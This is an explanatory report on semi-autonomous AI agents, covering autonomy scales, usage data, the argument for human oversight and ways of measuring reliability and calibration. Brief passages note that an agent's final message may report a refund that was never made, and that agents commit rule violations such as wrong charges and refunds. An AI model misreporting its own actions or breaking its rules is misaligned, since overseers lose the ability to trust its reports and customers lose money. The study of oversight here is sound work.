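# Semi-autonomous AI agents: the limits of their reliability and explainability, and the human oversight they need

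## What a semi-autonomous agent is, and how much freedom agents get

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can also look up the order, refund the money and email the customer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes agents from other systems by their ability to turn a goal in plain language into a plan of several steps and to carry out that plan through connections to other software.

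Most agents in use are semi-autonomous. They carry out many steps alone but depend on a person at some points to approve an action, correct a mistake, take over or accept the result. One common explanation is that agents still fail too often to work alone. Another is that they could already do more, but people limit them out of habit or caution. The evidence partly supports both explanations, but it is easy to misread without a few basic terms.

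### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop asking for a refund. Her son used her card without permission, and she found out only when the package arrived.

The *model* is the part that reads and writes text. By itself it cannot look up her order or move money. The *scaffold* is ordinary software around the model that supplies it with instructions (here, the shop's refund rules), a list of tools and a memory of what has happened so far. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. To find the order, the model writes a request in a fixed format, called a *tool call*. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Each such round is a *step*. The agent repeats this loop to check the delivery date and the refund rules, make the payment and send the email. It stops when the model writes a closing message instead of another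 tool call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of steps.

An agent's whole attempt at a task is a *run*, and the record of its messages, tool calls and results is a *trace*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" in its engineering guidance and advises several trials of each task because a model's output varies between trials. A trace doesn't always show the actual result of a run, since the agent's last message may report a refund that the payment system never made.

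A run can also go wrong when every tool call in it is correct. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models as support agents for a simulated seller of computer parts, and the customer's message above comes from that test. One task was to find the support tickets under "other" that belonged under "returns". OpenAI's GPT-5 retrieved this customer's ticket but did not flag it. She already had the package, so her request had to be a return rather than a cancellation, but the model failed to infer this.

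OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts tools by what they do. Data tools fetch information, action tools change something in another system, and orchestration tools let one agent call another. For oversight, the important distinction is between fetching information and changing something, since a mistaken search wastes a few seconds and a mistaken payment loses money. The guide lists handing a ticket to a person among the action tools, so escalation depends on the agent doing it at the right moment, which it can fail to do. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, the guide recommends escalation after errors and for high-risk decisions such as large refunds.

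### Three senses of autonomy

People use "autonomy" to mean at least three things. The first is capability, or what an agent can do without help. Developers measure this with tests, including estimates of the longest task an agent can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. The second is permission, or what the builder or user allows the agent to do without asking. The third is practice, or how far the agent actually gets before it stops or a person steps in.

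The refund agent might differ on all three. Perhaps it can handle nine in ten requests correctly, and the shop lets it pay out up to $50 without approval. In a given week it may still pay out very little on its own, because most customers forget to give an order number and the agent has to write back for it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose this separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act at all. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has hardly any agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it does sums all day unsupervised.

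In a study of its own users, Anthropic uses "autonomy" in the practical sense, as a property of a deployment that the model, the user and the product all shape. Both usages are reasonable, but it is a mistake to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other. A high test score does not settle how large a refund the shop should allow, and an agent held to a cautious limit might have done well without it.

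### A scale of levels, and a case that strains it

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation used by regulators and industry as a later example. Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents has five levels, which differ in the role left to the user. The refund examples in the table are illustrations.

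| Level | User's role | What the user does | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | A clerk handles the case and has the agent look up the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent checks the order while the clerk writes to the customer |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but may have no way to take over directly | The agent runs the case and asks the clerk how to read an unclear rule |
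| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent does everything, then waits for a click before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs; can only switch the agent off | The agent pays, and the clerk can read about it afterwards |

Feng and colleagues have doubts about the highest levels of autonomy. At level 4, users may approve actions without reviewing them, and an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. At level 5, small errors can compound over many steps, and they think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions they allow are closed environments where mistakes cannot reach the outside world, and work so complex that a user who intervened would only make it worse.

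The levels are easy to apply to an agent that affects the world as it goes along, but harder to apply to one that works alone for hours and then hands over a draft. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a case at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. Nuro's research agents work through the night to improve scores on evaluation metrics, and by morning they return finished pull requests (proposed code changes) for review. The night's work looks like level 5, because nobody collaborates, advises or approves while it happens. But an engineer must accept the code before it goes into use, and at level 4 a person signs off consequential actions.

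The agent's level depends on what counts as the task. If the task is to write a change, the agent works at or near level 5. If it is to change the company's software, the engineer is an approver. Level 4 seems the better description, provided that the agent stays inside a closed workspace overnight and the engineer actually reads the change. The workspace must be closed because a morning review can't stop an email that went out at 3am. The level doesn't record how carefully the user reviews the work, so an agent whose user glances at one payment and an agent whose user spends an hour on its code can both be at level 4.

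Feng and colleagues' proposed method for assigning the levels has a related problem. In this "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then gets a little more help in each round until its success rate passes a threshold. Finding the least help the agent needs is useful, but it measures capability, while the scale is supposed to describe a design choice.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used products and found that a single product often covers several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4. Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, works at level 4 or 5. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at levels 1 to 3 while someone configures an agent and at level 5 once a database change triggers that agent. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause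 or stop the agent, but four that act autonomously had none. The Index relied on public documents and letters from developers and did not test the products, so a product with no documented control may still have one.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of published definitions and scales, repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This seems to conflict with the level 5 entries, mostly because the scales define their top levels differently. One scale in the comparison reserves its top level for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. Feng and colleagues' level 5 requires only that the user has no part in the task at hand, so a simple email responder can qualify.

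### What builders allow

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give the fullest account of the limits that builders set on their agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use and ran an online survey, which drew 306 valid responses. Their main analysis uses the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot phase.

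Builders gave their agents little freedom. In 68% of the deployed systems the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval completes each stage by itself, but always in the same order: it looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system) behind strict automated checks. Other teams gave agents permission to read but not to write. An agent that diagnoses outages, for example, files a report, and an engineer decides what to do.

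Some of the percentages come from few respondents. Every survey question was optional, so the figures on steps come from 60 respondents. The finding that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation comes from 31 respondents, who could select several methods, and about half of them (52%) also selected evaluation by another language model. The 74% therefore measures how many teams use human evaluation, while the evidence that people are the main check comes from the interviews. The finding that reliability is the top challenge comes from 29 respondents, 11 of whom (38%) ranked "core technical performance" first. That category includes reliability, but also response time, scalability and computing resources. No other category came close, though, and the interviews also suggest that reliability is the top challenge.

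The sample is also skewed, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events on agents, and set out to study successful deployments. Projects that teams had given up on are largely missing. They describe their results as qualitative evidence, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study's age is a bigger limitation. The teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which later models have long since surpassed. A limit of ten steps was sensible for many teams in 2025, but it may be a poor guide to what a team would choose now.

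Some limits on agents have reasons other than a fear of errors. The interviewed teams gave three reasons for capping the number of steps: the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of an agent's plans, and the time users would have to wait. Pan and colleagues also suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, not just a stopgap until models improve.

### What users allow

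In Pan and colleagues' cases, builders set the limits on agents. Users set many of the limits in general-purpose tools, and the best evidence on these tools comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which customers use to build their own agents. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but can see only individual tool calls in the API.

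Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns, where the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Users changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong.

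That is plausible, but Anthropic itself offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more correction. The product also required approval of each action by default, so some of the change may come from users eventually changing that default. Interrupting more often also doesn't necessarily mean catching a larger share of mistakes, and measuring that share would require counting the mistakes that nobody interrupted.

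Many of the reasons for stopping have little to do with error. When Claude stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval before an action (11%). When people interrupted, they most often supplied missing technical context or a correction (32%), or found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the requirements (5%). Better models should need fewer corrections, but users will still have to share passwords and decide what they want.

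The API data cover a wider range of work. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67% of tool calls) than for minimal ones (87%), perhaps because it is impractical for a person to approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

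Claude made all of these classifications, and Anthropic's manual checks showed that it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the involvement visible in the data, though customers might also review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. All of the tool calls came from one company's models, and nearly half were for software engineering.

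Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done), while Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, with about five for users whom a classifier rated as novices at the task and about 12 for experts. The users best able to judge the work therefore also delegated more of it at a time. These figures exclude sessions that ran without a user present, which are a substantial part of the total.

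Permissions have loosened further since then. From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans use an automated check instead of asking a person to approve each action. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission prompts switched off.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from its February data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It had two main reasons. First, the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model, so something besides capability must have been driving the increase, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks or a better product. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

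It then compared its figures with a capability test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half of the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But in Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

The two numbers measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the large gap between them cannot show how much freedom is going unused. Five hours is how long a person would need, while 42 minutes is how long the agent ran, and a fast agent might get through five hours of human work in that time. METR's tests also have no user to consult and no real-world consequences. In addition, the agent completes five-hour tasks only half of the time, and few businesses would leave it unsupervised at that success rate.

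The other two reasons are better, though neither is conclusive. Smooth growth suggests that capability was not the only limit on agents' autonomy, but it doesn't suggest that more autonomy would have been safe. The staff figures show fewer interventions alongside better results, as one would expect from an overhang. However, the models improved over the same months, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make a similar claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all sell agents.

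Data from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, give the idea firmer support. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's workers with outside users in the week before June 11, 2026. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations never ran two agents at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% kept to one at a time, and nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point. The median OpenAI employee ran agents for 2.5 hours a day, and the heaviest 1% for about 71 hours or more, counting agents that ran in parallel. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone decided how people use agents, use should look similar wherever the same model is available. They attribute the differences to context: access to files and systems, the skills of the workforce, what managers expect, and whether anyone is set up to review the output.

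That last item has two possible explanations. Outside users may be underusing the tool, or they may lack the review that makes long delegation workable, in which case their caution is sound. The study also measures use, not correctness. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports from the same research that 70.2% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request worth more than an hour of human work. That figure counts requests, whether or not the agent completed them.

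Ritchie and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that the ten-step limits Pan and colleagues found reflect real gaps in capability. In their simulated shop, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 customer-support tasks. Their evidence is limited because it comes from a single simulated retailer, the models date from December 2025 or earlier, and Surge AI, the company behind the study, built the test environment.

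Each side could be right about a different kind of work. Most of the evidence for an overhang comes from software, which is unusually easy to check because one can run the code and see whether it passes its tests. When an agent misreads a refund request, no such test catches the mistake. An overhang therefore seems likely in coding but remains unproven elsewhere. Settling the question would take experiments that give agents more freedom on the same tasks and count the errors that go uncaught.

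### The argument for oversight

Even a large overhang would not show that agents can do without people, because the case for oversight does not rest on capability alone. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. Agents fail at a rate that matters.
2. They do not dependably flag their own failures.
3. Some of those failures are costly or irreversible.
4. Nobody can dependably explain what caused them.
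5. A human reviewer catches enough of them, at an acceptable cost.
6. Therefore, agents should work under human oversight.

The first four premises support having some safeguard, but an automated check, tighter permissions or a decision not to use an agent at all might be enough. Only the fifth is a reason for the safeguard to be a person, and it is an empirical claim about people as much as about agents. The second affects how much work that person has, because if agents reliably flagged their failures, a reviewer could check only the flagged runs. A premise can also hold for one task but not another. A refund agent with a $10 limit barely meets the third, while the same agent with access to the company's bank account meets it easily.

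## Reliability: what it means and how it is measured

Suppose two refund agents each handle 90% of requests correctly. The first fails only when the customer paid partly with a gift card, which is true of one request in ten, and it always fails then. The second also fails on one request in ten, but with no pattern that anyone can find. A test that reports only *accuracy*, the average rate of success, gives both agents the same score. In a month with 1,000 requests, a shop using the first agent could send the 100 gift-card requests to a clerk and leave the other 900 to the agent. A clerk would have to check all 1,000 requests to catch the second agent's 100 mistakes.

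*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to measure this difference. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns how it fails. The way an agent fails determines how much a human reviewer has to read.

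Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet work for agents, because it requires a clear idea of what counts as failure, what demands the system will meet and what conditions it will run in. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may meet any web page or request, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers therefore looked at what aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries test for, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve measures instead of estimating a single probability. They exclude deliberate attacks, uptime and ease of repair.

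### Four dimensions and twelve measures

*Consistency* means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. *Robustness* means that it keeps working when conditions change slightly. *Predictability* means that its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. *Safety*, in the narrow sense used here, means that the agent seldom breaks its rules and does little harm when it does. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

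| Dimension | Measure | What it captures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often | 1 minus the average difference between the runs' action frequencies |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take the actions in the same order | 1 minus the average share of actions one must edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
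| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay steady | e to the power −v, where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Effect of tool errors and timeouts | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Effect of new data formats or renamed fields | The same ratio, with changed formats |
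| Robustness | Prompt | Effect of rewording the request | The same ratio, with reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, across groups of similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence |
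| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent keeps to its rules | Share of tasks with no violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | How bad the violations are | 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation per offending task (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

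The two measures of an agent's path are easy to confuse. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, reads the refund rules, pays and sends an email in one run, then swaps the first two steps in the next. The measure that compares the mix of actions is 1, because both runs contain the same actions. The measure that compares their sequence is only 0.5, because two of the four positions differ. That difference would matter to an auditor who expects a fixed procedure, but not to the customer.

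Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of three scores: consistency, robustness and predictability. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, paths and resources. The robustness score is the average of its three ratios, and the predictability score is the Brier score.

The average excludes safety because a rare disaster would barely change it. The safety score is instead 1 minus the product of how often violations happen and how severe they are. If the refund agent breaks a rule in 5% of tasks, always with medium severity, it gets 1 − 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.975. That score looks reassuring partly because the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. A refund to the wrong customer and an emptied bank account could both be rated near the top of that scale, so even when the safety score is high, someone still needs to read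 the violations themselves.

### Repeating the same task

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the ordinary idea of reliability. If an agent attempts three tasks five times each, and solves the first every time, the second three times and the third never, its success rates (p) are 1, 0.6 and 0. Its outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the three tasks, which is (1 + 0.04 + 1) / 3 = 0.68. Its accuracy is 53%, since it succeeded in 8 of 15 runs. The task it never solves adds as much to its consistency as the task it always solves.

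The formula is based on the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This variance peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half of the time. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The score drops quickly when runs disagree, and four successes out of five give only 0.36. Small samples raise the score a little because a few runs can agree by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would average 0.2 over five runs, not 0. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion, the researchers wanted to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate an ideal long-run figure. The tracker also notes that the formula in the study's preprint wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so consistency figures from before the correction are out of date.

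With enough runs, the agent that fails on gift cards would have an outcome consistency of 1, since it always succeeds or always fails on any given request. The erratic agent would score (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. However, a score of 1 does not mean that the shop can tell in advance which requests will fail. An agent that always failed on the same arbitrary tenth of requests would also score 1, but the shop would have no rule for deciding which requests to send to a clerk.

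Researchers often use two simpler measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. At 90% per attempt, the erratic agent, whose failures are random, has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row and is almost certain to succeed at least once. For the agent that fails on gift cards, both measures are 90% averaged across tasks, because repeating a request doesn't change the result. So the erratic agent looks better if one success is enough, but much worse if every attempt has to succeed.

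The right measure of reliability depends on the job. A programmer can ask for eight versions of a piece of code, test each and keep one that passes. A shop can't handle refunds this way, because each attempt pays out money. The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds is a useful measure only if failed attempts do no harm and a person or a test can identify a successful one.

The same set of runs can be used to estimate reliability for different values of k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out the standard estimate, which averages over all possible groups of k runs from that set. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, for example, nine of the ten possible pairs contain at least one success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in two tries is 90%. Three of the pairs contain two successes, so the estimated chance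 of succeeding both times is 30%.

### Calibration and discrimination

A reviewer could skip most of the checking if the agent's confidence showed which runs had gone wrong. This depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones. But developers and researchers often report calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. An agent can have excellent calibration even if its confidence is useless for finding failed runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model whose confidence is always its average success rate. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

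The table compares two ways a hypothetical agent that handles 90 of 100 refund requests correctly might state its confidence. When a success and a failure have the same stated confidence, the pair counts as half, following the convention in Princeton's *Methodology*.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score (reversed, so higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every request | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
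| 60% on every success, 40% on every failure | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The confidence scores in the second row are far too low, but a clerk who checked every request scored below 50% would find all ten mistakes by reading just ten cases. With the scores in the first row, the clerk must check everything or nothing. Yet the first row has the better Brier score. To judge whether an agent can direct a reviewer's attention, evaluators should therefore look at discrimination separately, not only at the overall predictability score.

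Training can improve an agent's calibration without making it better at identifying which tasks it will complete. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) reports that training agents to state their confidence at each step lowered their average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, much closer to the actual success rate of 0.057 per step. Much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that it usually fails. In one test, training was almost no help in choosing which whole tasks to trust. Among the half of tasks with the highest confidence, 35% to 36% succeeded with training, compared with 36% without it.

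### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. They used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors.

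The researchers ran each task five times. They turned off random word selection in models that allowed it, so the remaining variation came from small effects in the computing hardware and software. They then ran the tasks again with five rewordings of each request, including typos and abbreviations, and with changed data formats. In another condition, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to judge from the records of each run whether the agent had broken any rules.

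Their main conclusion is that 24 months of progress brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, but don't rule out other explanations, such as task difficulty.

Consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, and its accuracy was 79.5% and 62.8%, respectively.

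In the robustness tests, most models coped well with faults and changed formats, but rewording a request still caused trouble for some. The test design may partly explain why faults caused less trouble than rewording. In the study's published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one simulated fault in ten would remain after these retries, so faults would affect roughly 2% of all calls rather than 20%. If the experiments ran as the pseudocode describes, the near-perfect scores show only that agents can handle occasional faults. Rewording had a greater effect on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because a slightly different reading of an open question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

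Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, keeping only the high-confidence runs gave no better accuracy than keeping a random selection. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were the only exceptions, and their gains were modest.

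On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate of the 15 agents, at 79.2%, has the lowest discrimination, at 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. This may be because an agent can often correct the mistakes it notices while working, so most of its remaining failures are ones it can't detect. If that guess is right, more accurate agents aren't necessarily better at flagging their own failures, but one agent's result is weak evidence.

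Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which is a problem for a shop that lets an agent pay out money.

These findings have limits, most of which the researchers list. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each was run with only one scaffold, so a different scaffold might change the results. τ-bench had 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, and an accurate agent produces few failures from which to measure discrimination. A single language model judged safety, and human checks of its scores are planned for future work. Turning off random word choice may also have made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use, where some randomness can help accuracy.

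### Other tests and newer models

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repetition, rewording and faults in a single test. Its 20 tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checked the final state of the records. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and in 88.1% after moderate changes, such as paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of a request. GPT-4o succeeded in 88.8% of runs after the same changes.

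The result is consistent with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that wording matters, but it comes from a small experiment on two models that are now old. Given the number of runs, the two Gemini percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160. The evidence on fault types is even weaker. Gupta names rate limits (a service's refusal to accept more requests for a while) as the most damaging fault, but their results differed from those for a mixture of faults by only two runs out of 80. The experiment also made only two attempts per task, so it could not show much about whether agents succeed many times in a row. Gupta advises readers to expect 70% to 80% in production when a benchmark score is 90%, but that range is a rule of thumb, since none of the experiments took place in production.

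Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, offer much stronger evidence, from newer models, on how agents perform when a task is repeated. They tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran every task 20 times from the same starting point. A run passed only if the agent made all the right changes to the records and no others.

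| Model | Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 differ by 9 points on a single attempt and by 30 points when every attempt has to succeed. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed at a task 20 times in a row, so its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks. It completed nearly half of the tasks every time, and its average on the rest, calculated from these figures, is about 36%. It resembles the agent that fails on gift cards more than the erratic one, provided somebody can tell in advance which tasks it will complete reliably. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over many more tasks.

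Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so no error message or broken tool call would have alerted a clerk. The tasks are simulations with cooperative customers, and real customers could make them harder.

Two newer models show a similar trade-off in coding. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested agents on engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved more tasks at least once, 47 against 36, but GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks on all five runs, 15 against 9. A team with good automated tests might prefer Claude Opus 5.5 and pick its best attempt, while a team that needs the first attempt to be right has a reason to choose GPT-6 Astra.

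On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable total score of all the models from one full run to the next, yet its results on individual tasks varied the most. Better results on some tasks offset worse results on others. A company that gets the same total each time it runs a benchmark therefore learns very little about whether the agent will perform a particular task consistently.

### Can reliability be separate from capability?

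Rabanser and colleagues describe their four dimensions of reliability as independent of raw capability, but they are only partly independent. Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different reliability. At 80% accuracy, for example, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. However, an agent that almost always succeeds has to be consistent, because outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is accuracy. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

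An agent that almost always fails also scores high on outcome consistency. On GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, and the most accurate, at 79.2%, both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks of one type. Its outcome consistency on those tasks would be a perfect 1, even though it was not reliable at them.

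Agents can become steadily more useful even when their consistency improves slowly or not at all. A model that goes from very low to very high accuracy passes through a middle range where it solves many tasks only some of the time, so its consistency may well fall before it rises. The share of tasks solved on every run is a better measure of whether agents have become more useful.

The Brier score similarly depends on accuracy. An agent that always states its own success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even if it cannot tell its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, would have scored about 0.84 this way. Its actual confidence ratings scored slightly worse, at 0.80.

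The overall scale also makes gains look small. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the lowest-scoring agent on Princeton's tracker has a reliability of 0.69, although it completes only 16.7% of its tasks. The highest-scoring agent has a reliability of 0.87 and completes 74.6%. Between the two agents, the shortfall from perfect reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, or by 58%, while the failure rate drops by 70%. Reliability still lags behind accuracy on this comparison, but by much less than it appears to on a graph of the raw scores. The claim of a large general lag is therefore less secure than two of the specific findings behind it, that strong agents still fail on tasks they have already solved and that their confidence often does not indicate when they will fail.

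Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability need not be measured because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy is trivially consistent, but reply that current models are far from this on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models reach that accuracy, it matters whether an agent fails on the same tasks every day or on different ones.

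The point about harder benchmarks is weak, because a shop's refund requests do not get harder each time a new model comes out. An agent could become nearly perfect at one firm's work while still failing half of a new benchmark. A stronger reply is that accuracy would have to be extremely high. In their plain-language account, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes job would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They acknowledge that extending their early results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, but they give reasons not to believe it. Neither forecast has much evidence behind it yet. On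 Li and colleagues' business tasks, the best model scored 66.5%, far below either threshold.

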